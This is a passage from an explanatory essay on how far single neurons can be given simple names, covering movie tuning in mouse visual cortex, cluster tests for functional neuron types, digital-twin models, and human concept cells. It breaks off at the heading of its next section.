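The share of tuned cells was nearly double that reported for classic stimuli, such as small striped patches, in the same dataset. Purandare and Mehta warn that the two numbers are hard to compare. Each classic stimulus appeared for a quarter of a second, while the film changed every 30 milliseconds and each frame resembled the one before it. The tests also differed. An earlier calcium imaging analysis found only about 40% of cells selective for movies, so the recording method may matter as much as the stimulus.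 Purandare and Mehta also limited the analysis to active cells that were probably excitatory, which excluded many of the quiet cells whose tuning would be hardest to detect.

Sixty repeats can reveal small effects. Suppose a cell averages 5 spikes per second, but 6 during one second of the film. Over 60 showings, that second would yield about 360 spikes instead of 300. The difference of 60 is more than three times the typical chance variation if spikes arrive at random. A cell can therefore be tuned in the statistical sense while its firing changes by only a fifth. Such small changes don't seem to be the main explanation for the tuning in V1, where firing during a cell's preferred moments averaged 2.9 times what the shuffled data gave. They are a more serious concern in the subiculum, an output region of the hippocampus, where the ratio was only 1.14.

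Purandare and Mehta call each stretch of raised firing a "movie-field". A tuned V1 cell had 10.4 of them on average, and together they covered about 6 of the movie's 30 seconds. Half of the V1 fields lasted less than about 0.16 seconds, or five frames, but in a typical V1 cell the longest field lasted more than 50 times as long as the shortest.

These cells clearly respond to the film, but their responses to it don't show what feature each one detects. One cell might fire as a car passes, as a man turns his head and as a lamp comes into view, three moments with no obvious theme. Because a V1 cell receives its main visual input from a small patch of the screen, it might be responding to a dark diagonal edge that crossed the patch each time, to a sudden change in contrast, or to a blend of shape and movement that has no name. All of these would produce the same ten movie-fields, because the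 edge, the contrast and the movement change together in a film. To separate them, an experimenter would have to vary each one while holding the others constant, which is what the artificial stimuli were for.

Part of many cells' tuning may be a simple response to change between frames. In V1 and other visual areas, the neurons as a group fired more in the parts of the film where successive frames differed most. Change can't fully explain every cell's tuning, though, because neurons recorded together in the same region preferred different moments.

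Purandare and Mehta also played the frames in a fixed but scrambled order. With 20 showings of each version, 92.4% of neurons in the visual areas were tuned to the normal film and 80.4% to the scrambled one, so tuning in most visual neurons did not depend on the original order. In the hippocampus, the share fell from 17.8% to 4.4%, close to chance. A list of the frames that accompany a hippocampal neuron's high firing would therefore be misleading as well as unnameable, because the same frames produced almost no tuning in a different order.

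### Running, face movements and internal state

Visual neurons also respond to what the animal is doing. Cristopher Niell and Michael Stryker reported in 2010 that the visual responses of most neurons in mouse V1 more than doubled when the animal began to run, while their selectivity for visual stimuli stayed the same. A vertical cell that fires 20 spikes per second at rest and 40 during running still prefers vertical bars to horizontal ones, so its name still describes its visual preference. But its firing rate alone is even harder to interpret, because it also depends on whether the animal is running.

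Later work found influences that do more than scale a neuron's responses up or down. Carsen Stringer and colleagues (2019) recorded more than 10,000 neurons at once in the mouse visual cortex, mostly to study activity without any stimulus. Much of this activity looked like noise, but the researchers could predict part of it from videos of the mouse's face. The prediction needed many separate measures of movement, not just a single scale from drowsy to alert. When the researchers showed pictures, the signals related to behaviour continued, and the visual responses added to them. A cell in these recordings might fire because of a picture, a twitch of the whiskers or both.

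Simon Musall and colleagues (2019) studied mice performing a decision task they had learned well. Movements that the task did not require, such as fidgeting, accounted for more of the activity across the cortex than the task itself. Some of these movements tended to occur at the same point in every trial, so averaging over trials did not remove them. Two neurons could have nearly identical average responses that reflected quite different mixtures of movement and task. This is a problem for any label based on a tuning curve, because the activity of a cell that seems to respond to a stimulus may instead reflect a movement the animal reliably makes when the stimulus appears.

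Running or alertness is unlikely to have produced the movie-fields. Purandare and Mehta repeated their analysis using only the periods when the mice stood still, and the tuning did not change. They also found tuning whether the pupils were wide, a sign of arousal, or narrow. These checks do not measure how much of a cell's total firing the film explains.

A 2025 study of variability in mouse visual cortex compared how well stimulus features, behaviour and internal brain activity predicted each neuron's firing. Stimulus features were the best predictor for 39.6% of the units in V1. For the other roughly 60%, behaviour or internal brain activity predicted firing better, even though V1 is the first cortical area to receive most visual signals. Those cells could still be reliably tuned to visual features, but a purely visual name for one of them would leave out the larger influence on its firing.

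The mouse may be an extreme case. Bharath Talluri and colleagues (2023) found that body and face movements explained very little of the activity in the visual cortex of monkeys, once they accounted for how eye movements change the image on the retina. Primates rely much more on vision than mice do, and their visual areas may be more specialised for it. The figures from mice may therefore not apply to people.

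### Whether the tuning lasts

A neuron's name is also less useful if it stops applying, and a visual neuron's response depends on what the animal has just seen. De Vries and colleagues describe an outside group's analysis of 2,365 neurons from the probe recordings. A single showing of stripes at one angle weakened the response to the same stripes for up to eight trials, or 22 seconds, even with other stimuli in between. The effect appeared in all six cortical areas, but cells in two visual regions of the thalamus, including the lateral geniculate nucleus, recovered after one or two trials.

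Another group found that the preferred angle or direction of some neurons shifted during a single experiment. The shift tended to be larger in cells whose firing was more closely tied to that of the surrounding population.

Over longer periods, stability depends on the stimulus. Tyler Marks and Michael Goard (2021) imaged the same V1 neurons in mice for several weeks. The neurons' responses to moving stripes were very stable, but their responses to natural movies gradually changed, a process neuroscientists call representational drift. Differences in response strength did not explain this. A cell could keep its preferred angle for weeks while the times at which it fired during a movie shifted.

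The easiest part of a V1 neuron's tuning to name, its preferred angle, also seems to be the most stable. The label "vertical" would still have been accurate at the end of the experiment, although the film moments that drove the cell most strongly would have changed. This may be because a film engages many other influences on the cell, including its connections with other neurons, and a small change in any of them could shift its response.

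Some apparent drift may come from changes in the animal's behaviour. Sadra Sadeh and Claudia Clopath (2022) reanalysed Allen recordings that others had used as evidence of drift, and found that behavioural changes contributed significantly to the changes in neural activity. If a mouse runs a lot on Monday and sits still on Thursday, a cell that responds to both running and pictures will seem to have changed its visual tuning. A researcher who knew everything the cell responds to would see that its tuning was stable and the mouse's behaviour had changed.

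### Models that predict single neurons

The standard model's poor record could mean that visual neurons have no simple preferences, or only that researchers were looking for the wrong ones. Some researchers now use artificial neural networks to find what a neuron prefers. They show an animal thousands of images, train a network to predict the neuron's response to each, and test its predictions on images left out of the training. A network that predicts those responses well is often called a "digital twin" of the neuron.

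An experiment can last only as long as the animal tolerates it, but a researcher can test a digital twin on millions of images overnight. The researcher can also start with a random image and adjust its pixels a little at a time to raise the predicted firing rate. The result is an estimate of the cell's ideal stimulus, which the researcher can then show to the animal to check whether the real neuron responds as predicted.

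Edgar Walker and colleagues (2019) synthesized images to drive individual neurons in mouse V1. These images drove the neurons more strongly than the striped patches that should work best under the standard model, and many contained corners, curves or other details that a simple edge detector should not respond to. This is good evidence that some of the neurons that looked unimpressive in earlier tests had definite preferences, but for images those tests had not included.

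Katrin Franke and colleagues (2025) used digital twins of neurons in macaque V1 and V4, a later visual area, to look for the features that suppress each neuron as well as those that excite it. Many of the neurons fired at a moderate rate by default, more for one visual feature and less for another. Their firing rates rose roughly linearly across natural images that ranged from the suppressing feature to the exciting one. The researchers found the same arrangement in mouse visual cortex.

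This gives a much shorter description than a list of weights, since two kinds of picture convey most of what changes the cell's firing rate. It also shows a problem with naming a neuron after the stimulus that excites it most. Suppose a cell fires 15 spikes per second by default, 30 for a fine speckled texture and 2 for a smooth curved outline. Calling it a "speckle cell" would leave out the outline, although a drop from 15 to 2 is as reliable a signal as a rise to 30. And a rate of 15 could mean that neither feature is present or that both are, so an observer would need to consult other cells to tell which.

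A digital twin with many parameters may predict a neuron's responses very well without showing why it fires. The researcher then has a model that is easier to experiment on than the neuron but still hard to understand. Its predictions may also fail on unfamiliar kinds of image, as happened with the simpler models of the face cells that Shi and colleagues studied.

Researchers can also find a neuron's preferred images without first building a model of the cell. Carlos Ponce, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues (2019) recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys, the high-level visual area where Rolls measured sparseness. They used a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture. They showed the monkey a set of these pictures and kept the lists whose pictures produced the most spikes. They then combined and slightly altered those lists to make the next set, and repeated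 the process until the firing levelled off.

The experimenters did not have to guess which features or categories the neurons might respond to. Some of the final pictures resembled animals or people the monkeys knew. Others were patterns of shape, colour and texture that fit no clear category but still made the neurons respond strongly.

These methods have made many visual neurons more predictable, and the experiments in which researchers showed the synthesized images to real neurons are hard to dismiss. But I don't think the methods have named most of those neurons, because a picture of what excites a cell most does not give us a phrase we can use to predict when it will fire.

 

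A fair test of a cell's name would check its predictions, as with any other model. One person would look at half of the images that excite or suppress the cell and write a short phrase. Someone else would use only that phrase to predict the cell's responses to the other half. If those predictions were nearly as accurate as the digital twin's, the cell would be nameable by the standard used here. For a V1 cell with a stable preferred angle, "upright edge, low on the left" might predict responses well for simple stimuli but not for films. Some inferior temporal cells have no phrase to test at present, because the pictures that excited them most belonged to no category.

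## Testing whether cortical neurons fall into functional types

Neurons would be easier to describe if they came in types. If 500 neurons recorded in a region fell into five groups whose members responded similarly, five descriptions, however long, would cover all of them. Neuroscientists say a region has categorical selectivity when its neurons form clusters, with similar response profiles within each cluster and gaps between clusters. Without gaps, any grouping is arbitrary, like dividing people into "tall" and "short".

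The neuroscientist Lorenzo Posani co-organised a workshop at a 2023 conference on whether cortical neurons fall into functional types, and told The Transmitter that the discussion was surprisingly vehement. The following year, Posani, Wang and colleagues at Columbia University and EPFL in Switzerland posted *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, which tested this across much of the mouse cortex and found clusters in only a few regions. *Nature* published a revised version in July 2026. Columbia's Zuckerman Institute announced the study, in *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, as evidence that specialist neurons exist but most neurons are generalists.

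The main result stayed the same through the revisions. Posani (2026), *Rarely categorical, highly separable neural representations along the cortical hierarchy*, is the abstract of a talk given three months before publication. It still describes clusters within single regions as rare and limited to primary sensory areas. The November 2024 preprint describes the method and individual results in detail.

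### The task and the recordings

The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, the consortium that produced the brain-wide map of Meshulam and colleagues. All its mice learned the same task. A visual stimulus appears on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turns a wheel to move it to the centre. The mouse gets a drop of water for a correct turn.

The contrast of the stimulus varies from 100% down to 0%, where the mouse can see nothing and has to guess. After the first 90 trials, the task runs in blocks in which the stimulus appears on one side 80% of the time, so a mouse that keeps track of the current block can still guess better than chance.

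Posani and colleagues left out the first 90 trials, in which both sides were equally likely, and trials in which the mouse took more than 0.8 seconds to move. They described the rest with eight variables:

| Variable | What it records |
|---|---|
| Block | which side is currently more likely |
| Side | where the stimulus appeared |
| Contrast | none, low or high |
| Choice | which way the mouse turned the wheel |
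| Outcome | water or negative feedback |
| Wheel | the wheel's velocity from moment to moment |
| Whisking | how much the whiskers are moving |
| Licking | when the mouse licks |

Meshulam and colleagues had concentrated on four variables: the stimulus, the choice, the feedback and the wheel movement. Adding whisking was sensible because Musall and colleagues had found that movements a task does not require can account for more cortical activity than the task does. Posani and colleagues still left out pupil size and paw and body movements because many sessions lacked those measurements.

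The preprint covers 13,733 neurons from 43 cortical regions, recorded in 153 sessions. The published version covers more than 14,000 neurons, also from 43 regions, according to SciTechDaily's *A Massive Study Reveals the Brain Is Far More Flexible* (2026). *The Brain as a Network of Meaning* reports about 180 sessions for the published version.

The preprint's sample included only neurons that averaged between 0.5 and 50 spikes per second. The lower limit excludes many of the slow-firing cells that juxtacellular recordings pick up, so any conclusion about "most neurons" from this dataset applies only to the more active ones.

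### Eight numbers for each neuron

The researchers used a regression, a simple kind of encoding model, to find which variables each neuron's activity varied with. The regression predicts the neuron's activity at each moment, from 0.2 seconds before the stimulus to 0.8 seconds after it, as a weighted sum of the eight variables. The weights can change during the trial because a neuron's activity might vary with the stimulus at first and with the choice later.

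With 100 time steps and eight variables, each neuron would need 800 separate weights. A formula with that many weights would fit the noise in the recordings along with the real responses. The researchers therefore used reduced-rank regression, which builds every weight's time course from a small set of basic shapes shared by all the neurons. They then added up each variable's weights over the trial, which left eight numbers per neuron. A neuron might score 6 for whisking, 2 for choice and close to 0 for everything else.

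On trials left out of the fitting, the regression explained an average of 16% of the variance in a neuron's activity. A simpler prediction, which used the neuron's average response in each task condition, explained about 6 percentage points less. Much of the unexplained variance must be noise. A neuron that averages 5 spikes per second fires in only about one of every twenty 10-millisecond steps, and no formula for its average rate can predict exactly which one. Some of the unexplained variance could reflect things that nobody measured, and the score cannot separate this from noise.

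Other data suggest that the profiles are at least repeatable. *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* applies the same kind of regression to 69 sessions, with 32 numbers per neuron instead of eight, and reports that the results are reproducible across laboratories.

Posani and colleagues then dropped the neurons that the regression fitted poorly, those for which it improved the variance explained by no more than 0.015. They did this because the profile of a neuron that follows none of the eight variables is mostly noise, and many such profiles near zero could distort a search for clusters. The results held with other thresholds. But without these neurons, the cluster test can't show how many cells respond to nothing in the task.

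### How the cluster test works

Each neuron's eight numbers give its position in an eight-dimensional space, so the neurons of one region form a cloud of points. The test for clusters in that cloud has five steps.

1. An algorithm called k-means divides the neurons into k groups. It places k centres in the cloud, assigns every neuron to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its neurons, and repeats until the groups stop changing.
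2. A silhouette score measures how well separated the groups are. The usual formula for one neuron is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other members of its own group and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. If a is 2 and b is 5, the score is 0.6. The researchers choose the k that gives the highest average score.
3. A computer generates an artificial population with the same number of neurons, drawn from a single Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in eight dimensions) with the same mean and covariance as the real data.
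4. The computer runs k-means and the silhouette score on the artificial population, and repeats this with many new ones.
5. The researchers subtract the average artificial score from the real score and divide by the standard deviation of the artificial scores. The result is a z-score.

For example, if a region scores 0.21 and its artificial populations average 0.18 with a standard deviation of 0.01, its z-score is 3.

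The comparison is necessary because k-means returns groups whether or not the data contain any, and a high silhouette score does not show that the groups are real. Suppose neurons differ in only one respect and their values follow a single bell curve, so there is just one group. If k-means splits the curve at its mean, the average silhouette score is about 0.55, far higher than the scores of around 0.2 in the preprint's two worked examples, one of which passed the test. Scores tend to be lower when there are more dimensions, so a score means little until it is compared with that of an unclustered cloud of the same shape.

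Matching the covariance gives the artificial cloud roughly the right shape, because the covariance measures how widely the neurons spread along each variable and which variables tend to go together. If the real neurons that follow the side of the stimulus also tend to follow the choice, the artificial neurons do too. But the artificial population can't have a gap between groups of neurons, because a Gaussian cloud has a single peak however it is stretched or tilted.

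The primary visual cortex shows how a chart of clusters can mislead. When the researchers sorted its neurons by group, five apparent types stood out. Two seemed to follow the block, two followed whisking, and one followed a combination of side, contrast and choice. But three of these groups also appeared in an artificial population that had no clusters.

This happens because the cloud is longer in some directions than others. If neurons differ greatly in how strongly they follow whisking, k-means will group the ones at the far end of the cloud into their own cluster. They will all look like "whisking cells", even though there may be no gap between them and the rest.

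The primary visual cortex still passed, because its real score was higher than the artificial ones. The chart for the dorsal anterior cingulate area, a prefrontal region, also showed an apparent whisking group and another that combined side and choice, but this region failed because its score was no better than an unclustered population would produce.

### Clusters in three regions

Only three regions in the preprint passed after correction for the number of regions tested: the primary visual cortex, the primary auditory cortex, and the part of the primary somatosensory cortex that handles touch from the upper limb.

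Three of about 20 tested regions showed significant clustering, not three of 43. The researchers tested only regions with at least 50 well-fitted neurons, and their plots label at most 20 regions. Primary sensory regions did not reliably show significant clustering. At least four other parts of the primary somatosensory cortex had enough well-fitted neurons to test and did not show it.

The Zuckerman Institute described neurons in primary sensory areas as behaving in specialised ways, but the clusters were not groups of edge detectors in the visual cortex or tone detectors in the auditory cortex. To find out which variables the clusters depended on, the researchers removed one at a time and measured how far the silhouette score fell. The most important variables were block, whisking, contrast and choice in the visual cortex, reward and whisking in the auditory cortex, and wheel and choice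 in the upper-limb region. None of the eight variables described a sound, so the test could not have found groups of auditory neurons that preferred different sounds. According to the preprint, the clusters are not well separated even in these three regions.

Clustering tended to be weaker in regions of the mouse cortex that anatomists rank higher, based on their connections, and this trend may be more informative than the list of regions that passed. Regions that mostly send signals to other regions rank low, and regions that mostly receive them rank high, so the primary sensory areas are near the bottom. The correlation between the ordering by rank and the ordering by clustering was −0.63, where −1 would mean that one exactly reversed the other.

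The trend held under two changes of method. The researchers had summed each weight over the trial, which discards its timing. When they kept the timing, the correlation was −0.67. The regression also depends on the eight variables being the right ones, so they tried an analysis without it. They divided the trials into 16 conditions by whisking, block, contrast and side, then clustered the neurons by their average firing rate in each condition, which gave a correlation of −0.62. This second check is only partly independent of the regression, because the conditions are based on four of the same variables.

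Posani and colleagues suggest that primary sensory regions inherit clusters from the separate streams of input they receive, and that later regions mix those streams. The correlation fits this explanation but does not test it. They also argue that mixing is useful because a population of varied neurons can distinguish more situations.

### Clusters across regions

Clusters reappeared in some cases when the researchers pooled neurons from regions that had shown no significant clustering on their own. They grouped these regions using six modules that other scientists had defined mainly from anatomical connections. Four of the modules contained such regions. Clustering had a z-score of about 7 in the somatomotor module, which deals with touch and movement, and about 5 in the medial module. The prefrontal and lateral modules showed no significant clustering. Pooling all the unclustered regions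 in the cortex also produced significant clustering.

The preprint is inconsistent about which modules passed. The passage's heading lists the lateral and somatomotor modules, but the text lists the medial and somatomotor ones. The text is probably right, since it gives the medial module's score and states that the lateral module did not pass.

Part of the increase may come from sample size. The more neurons in a population, the less its artificial scores vary, so the same slight clustering produces a larger z-score. For the same reason, a small region that fails the test could either have no types or have too few neurons, such as 60, to reveal them. Some of the effect is clearly real, though, because regions differ from one another. Regions with stronger anatomical connections had more similar average profiles, with a correlation of 0.45. According to the Zuckerman Institute, the researchers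 could also identify a neuron's module from its responses with surprising accuracy.

Posani compares this to a map of voters, where whole districts lean one way but each contains a mixture of opinions. Similarly, knowing that a neuron is in the somatomotor module gives some idea of what its activity is likely to track, but in most regions neurons don't divide further into types.

Some evidence from other species is similar. Posani and colleagues cite work by Meenakshi Khosla, Nancy Kanwisher and others that found consistent large-scale structure in the visual and auditory systems of humans and monkeys. Preliminary results showed no such structure within smaller regions that specialise in one category, such as faces. The human data came from brain scans, which average over many thousands of neurons, so the scans could easily have missed types among individual cells.

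### Evidence for functional types

The best evidence that cortical neurons do fall into functional types comes from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps animals evaluate their options. In 2019, Junya Hirokawa, Adam Kepecs and colleagues recorded from it while rats performed a task that combined judgements about a stimulus with judgements about reward. The neurons fell into distinct groups, and each group's responses matched one quantity in a model of how the rats decided, such as their confidence in a choice. A 2021 study of the same region in rats also found distinct groups, which carried information about previous and current rewards.

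A lax test is unlikely to explain the difference, because Hirokawa and colleagues also compared their data with an unclustered Gaussian population, and Posani and colleagues based their comparison on that one. The two studies differ more in what they tested. Posani and colleagues' plots of clustering include at most one subdivision of the orbitofrontal cortex. Their eight variables also include neither confidence nor reward size, so groups of neurons that followed those quantities would have been hard to detect. The mouse results therefore don't refute the orbitofrontal ones, but they make it risky to assume that the rest of the cortex is organised in the same way.

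Hirokawa and colleagues also found that orbitofrontal neurons that send their output to the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, tended to carry a combined estimate of value. A neuron's type might therefore depend on where its signals go, and a search that used only responses could miss it. Posani and colleagues found little sign that differences in the genes neurons use produce functional clusters. They point to a study of the mouse visual cortex in which the effect of an animal's behavioural state on a neuron varied gradually along a genetic continuum.

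Some studies of decisions in rodents have found types, but in 2014 David Raposo, Matthew Kaufman and Anne Churchland reported no distinct categories of neuron in the rat posterior parietal cortex, which combines information from several senses. Churchland, who helped to produce the recordings that Posani and colleagues used, told The Transmitter that a less structured arrangement may be easier to build because growing connections would not need to find precise targets.

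Recordings from the mouse taste cortex are harder to classify. Researchers had mice make decisions about mixtures of tastes. While the mice sampled a mixture, population activity varied in proportion to the mixture's composition. Just before the decision, the activity switched to a pattern that reflected only the mouse's upcoming choice. The researchers sorted individual neurons by these two patterns and described separate subpopulations for sensory, perceptual and decision-related information.

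That work uses "categorical" differently, to describe a neuron whose firing jumps between two levels instead of rising gradually with the mixture. Sorting neurons by patterns chosen in advance will also produce groups even if there are no gaps between them. In Posani and colleagues' test, the taste region showed no significant clustering, but that is weak evidence against taste-related types because the mice tasted only the water they earned.

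Research on the prefrontal cortex suggests that neurons might instead be grouped by the operation they perform. In 2026, Yuma Osako, Mriganka Sur, Timothy Buschman and colleagues reported that the same subset of neurons can hold either an action or a sensory stimulus in working memory, according to MIT's *Flexible brain circuits can switch between different tasks*. Osako interprets this as a population performing "the same computation on different kinds of information".

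If that is right, a short phrase such as "holds an item in memory" might describe what the group does, although no phrase about stimuli or actions would describe what its neurons respond to. Posani and colleagues' regression would probably miss such a group because it describes each neuron by the variables that neuron follows. A memory neuron that followed both the stimulus and the choice would look like any other neuron that responds to a mixture of variables.

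The answer can also depend on which neurons are included. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes an artificial network that chooses between options. To look for categorical coding, the researchers kept only units for which a single variable explained at least half of the variance. To study the wider population, they required only a statistically significant effect that explained at least 0.5% of the variance. They describe the result as a dual strategy, with categorical coding in the most selective units and mixed coding in the general population. Posani and colleagues' threshold is much closer to the lenient one. Real neurons are too noisy for the 50% threshold to apply directly, but a small group of highly selective neurons could still go unnoticed in a large and varied population.

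The biggest reason for caution about the mouse result is probably that the task was simple. In the original discussion section of their preprint, Posani and colleagues described it as relatively simple and noted that the mice were often over-trained, though they later called it "complex" in the abstract. In modelling work that the preprint cites, artificial networks needed distinct groups of units only when they were trained on more complex tasks. Mice that had to switch between several tasks might show types that this task could not reveal. Stefano Fusi, one of the senior researchers on the study, also told The Transmitter that neurons might behave differently in emotional, real-world situations.

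There is also a theoretical argument for functional types. Under some assumptions, giving each variable its own group of neurons saves energy and connections. Posani and colleagues reply that the saving may be trivial compared with the large amount of energy the brain uses all the time, though neither side has measured the saving.

Some of the disagreement is about words. Khosla, Benna and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Fusi and Kanwisher, argue that terms such as "category selectivity" and "mixed selectivity" lack consistent definitions, and that some results depend on which variables researchers use to describe a neuron. The taste and orbitofrontal studies, for example, use "categorical" in different senses.

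### Types and names

A region can be full of neurons with nameable preferences and still have no functional types. Suppose 180 cells each prefer an edge at a different angle, one for every degree. Each preference has a simple name, such as "edge at 37 degrees", but the angles are evenly spaced, so the cells have no natural division into groups. The cluster test would correctly find no clusters. It would also find none if five neurons in a region of 500 each fired for a different familiar animal, because no two of those five would be alike.

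Even the artificial populations contain some neurons with simple profiles. If neurons follow only two variables, side and whisking, and their profiles form a round Gaussian cloud, about 22% of them will lie within 10 degrees of an axis, which means that one variable affects them more than five times as strongly as the other. Someone could select these cells and publish a convincing chart of "side neurons" and "whisking neurons". The labels would be fairly accurate for those cells, even though the population has no types and most of its neurons mix the two variables. With eight equally important variables, very few neurons would be this selective for one.

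Neurons may also form a type that has no obvious everyday name. One candidate is the group in the primary visual cortex that followed side, contrast and choice together.

In the Zuckerman Institute's announcement, Fusi said of specialised neurons, "We're saying they are the exceptions," which implies that most neurons are generalists. The cluster test supports a narrower claim, that neurons in most of the tested regions do not divide into distinct groups. It doesn't measure how many variables each neuron responds to. To measure that, researchers could predict each neuron's activity from its single best variable and compare the result with a prediction from all eight. If the best variable did nearly as well, the neuron would be nameable for this task, even if it had no close neighbours in the cloud.

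Fusi also warns that one neuron's activity is a difficult guide to what is happening in the task, and the regression supports this independently of the cluster test. All eight variables together explained only 16% of the variance in a typical neuron's activity from trial to trial. Even a neuron that responded only to whisking would be a poor guide to whether the whiskers were moving at any given moment if whisking explained only 16% of its variance.

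## Concept cells in the human brain and the neurons around them

Concept cells in the human medial temporal lobe are the strongest candidates for neurons that stand for nameable things, and the closest known match to the grandmother cell of Lettvin's joke. But they are a small minority of the cells that researchers record there, and researchers find them by searching for pictures that make them fire.

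### Recording from patients

When drugs fail to control epilepsy, surgeons can sometimes remove the tissue where the seizures start. To locate it, they implant electrodes deep in the brain and monitor the patient in hospital. Some patients agree to let researchers add much finer wires that can record from single neurons. In *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026) describe bundles of nine such wires, which stick out about 4 millimetres beyond the tip of each electrode. Most patients had ten bundles, and the researchers recorded about 63 neurons per session on average.

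Doctors choose where the electrodes go based on medical need, and researchers can't move the wires to find more responsive cells. Instead, they look for pictures that the cells they can record respond to. In the morning, they show the patient about 100 pictures of people, animals, scenes and objects, each for one second and six or ten times. They sort the spikes by neuron, look for pictures that made a cell fire selectively, and use those pictures in the main experiment a few hours later. Bausch and colleagues kept only four pictures per session.

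This screening makes responsive cells look more common in the main experiment than they would with randomly chosen pictures. It also misses cells that respond most strongly to something the pictures didn't include, such as the patient's cousin.

Testing so many pictures produces some false positives, which researchers may catch in the later session. Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, found 33 cells that distinguished between two people or places during a memory task, and 31 of them also responded to their preferred picture when the patient simply looked at it.

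### The Jennifer Aniston cell

In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, Itzhak Fried and colleagues reported recordings from eight patients. One cell in the hippocampus fired for pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all for other faces, buildings or animals. It did not fire for pictures of her with the actor Brad Pitt, so even this famous cell did not quite stand for Aniston. Another cell fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman, and the letters of her name.

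The researchers recorded 993 cells, of which 132, or 13%, responded to at least one picture. Of those, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same person, landmark, animal or object. That is about 5% of the cells recorded, even though the researchers had already selected the pictures by screening. Eight of the 51 responded to two different people, or to a person and an object.

The sorting software could not separate 650 of the 993 recordings into single neurons, so some apparent preferences for two things may come from neighbouring neurons whose signals were merged.

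The 51 cells passed a test with pictures, and the researchers tried written names in only some sessions. Later experiments added spoken names. *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep* uses the fuller definition, in which a concept cell responds to different pictures of a person or object and to the written and spoken name. Few cells that researchers call concept cells have had to pass all of those tests.

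### How many things one cell responds to

An experimenter who has shown a patient 100 pictures has not tested the cell's response to the thousands of other things the patient could recognise. In 2006, Stephen Waydo, Quian Quiroga and colleagues estimated statistically that a typical cell responds to about half a percent of concepts. They based the estimate on the numbers of cells recorded, pictures shown and responses.

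Suppose that each concept activates a random 0.5% of cells. The probability that a cell does not respond to a given picture is then 0.995, and the probability that it responds to none of 100 pictures of different things is 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 0.61. So about 39% of cells will respond to at least one picture. If the patient knows 10,000 concepts, each cell will respond to about 50 of them. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

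| Share of cells that each concept drives | Cells that respond to at least one of 100 pictures | Concepts per cell, out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 10 |
| 0.25% | 22% | 25 |
| 0.5% | 39% | 50 |
| 2% | 87% | 200 |

About three-quarters of the responsive cells in the 0.5% example would respond to exactly one of the 100 pictures. Each would look like a grandmother cell but would also respond to about 50 other concepts that the experimenter never tested. If all of those concepts came up equally often in daily life, only about one in 50 of the cell's bursts of firing would be a response to the person it was named after. We could predict that a cell named after Jennifer Aniston would fire when she appeared, but its firing would be weak evidence that she had appeared.

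The idea of one cell for one person is also wrong because many cells respond to the same person. If the medial temporal lobe contains about a billion neurons and 0.5% of them respond to a given concept, that is 5 million neurons. If only one cell stood for Jennifer Aniston, a researcher recording 50 random cells would have one chance in 20 million of finding it. Researchers do find such cells using only a few wires, so each concept must drive a great many of them.

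The estimate of 50 concepts per cell is probably too high for an average neuron. Experimenters use pictures of familiar people and things, which are more likely to produce a response, and their wires miss neurons that never fire. The calculation also treats all cells as alike, but cells in a larger sample differed.

### Responsive cells and their quiet neighbours

In *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons*, Reber, Bausch and colleagues (2019) showed 25 patients the same 100 pictures instead of choosing pictures to suit each patient's cells. They used ten pictures from each of ten categories, such as birds, furniture and musical instruments. Of the 4,917 cells they recorded, 785 (16%) responded to at least one picture.

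The average probability that a cell would respond to a given picture ranged from about 0.25% to 2%, depending on the category and the brain region. If all cells had been equally responsive, 22% would have responded to at least one picture even at the lowest of these probabilities. Only 16% did, so the responses must be concentrated in fewer cells. Among the cells that responded, the share responding to exactly one picture was only 57% in the hippocampus, 43% in the amygdala and 35% in the parahippocampal cortex, a neighbouring area involved in recognising scenes. If all cells had been alike and 16% of them had responded, more than 90% of those should have responded to exactly one. Some cells therefore respond to many things, and most respond to very few ordinary objects or none.

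When a cell did respond to several pictures, the pictures often belonged to the same category. A single broader name, such as "fruit", might describe what such a cell responds to.

Reber and colleagues then looked at the other 84% of cells, which had failed the test for every picture. For each picture, they listed the average change in firing of each of these cells, then measured how similar the lists were. Two birds produced more similar lists than a bird and a chair. The changes in any one cell were too small or too variable to count as responses, but across thousands of cells they were consistent enough to show the category. Four pixel-by-pixel measures of image similarity did not produce the same grouping.

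With all the cells included, a decoder trained on five examples of each category could recognise the category of the other five. A decoder used to identify individual pictures tended to confuse members of the same category. This pattern would be hard to explain if the region contained only independent detectors for single things, since a detector for one bird would not be expected to resemble a detector for another.

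### A whole film

Screening pictures usually show one thing in isolation, unlike most of what people see. Gerken and colleagues, in *Decoding movie content from neuronal population activity*, had 29 patients watch all 83 minutes of the film *500 Days of Summer* and recorded from 2,286 cells, nearly all in the medial temporal lobe. They labelled each frame by which of three characters it showed, whether the setting was indoors or outdoors, and whether it followed a cut.

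A cell counted as responsive to a character if it fired more in the second after the character appeared than in the second before. Only 46 cells, or 2%, responded to Summer, one of the two leads. Far more responded to camera cuts, including 193 of 373 cells (52%) in the parahippocampal cortex. "The shot has changed" is a short everyday phrase, so some of these cells may stand for something nameable, though Barlow probably meant more significant events.

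The researchers then asked how much the cells revealed together. Because every patient saw the same film, they could line up the recordings frame by frame and treat all 2,286 cells as if they came from one brain. They trained an artificial network to judge whether Summer was on the screen from the spikes in the 0.8 seconds before and after each frame. They scored it with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

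Here p₀ is the share of frames that the decoder labels correctly and pₑ is the share it would get right by chance. A score of 0 means chance performance and 1 means perfect. Summer appears in about half the frames, so the decoder's score of 0.31 means it labels about 65% of all frames correctly.

That is a modest result, but clearly better than chance. The decoder scored 0.36 for the presence of any person, 0.31 for indoors versus outdoors, and 0.23 for Tom, the other lead. It scored lowest for cuts, at about 0.2, although far more single cells responded to them. For the characters, a simple weighted sum of the cells' activity worked about as well as the network.

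### The 32-second gap

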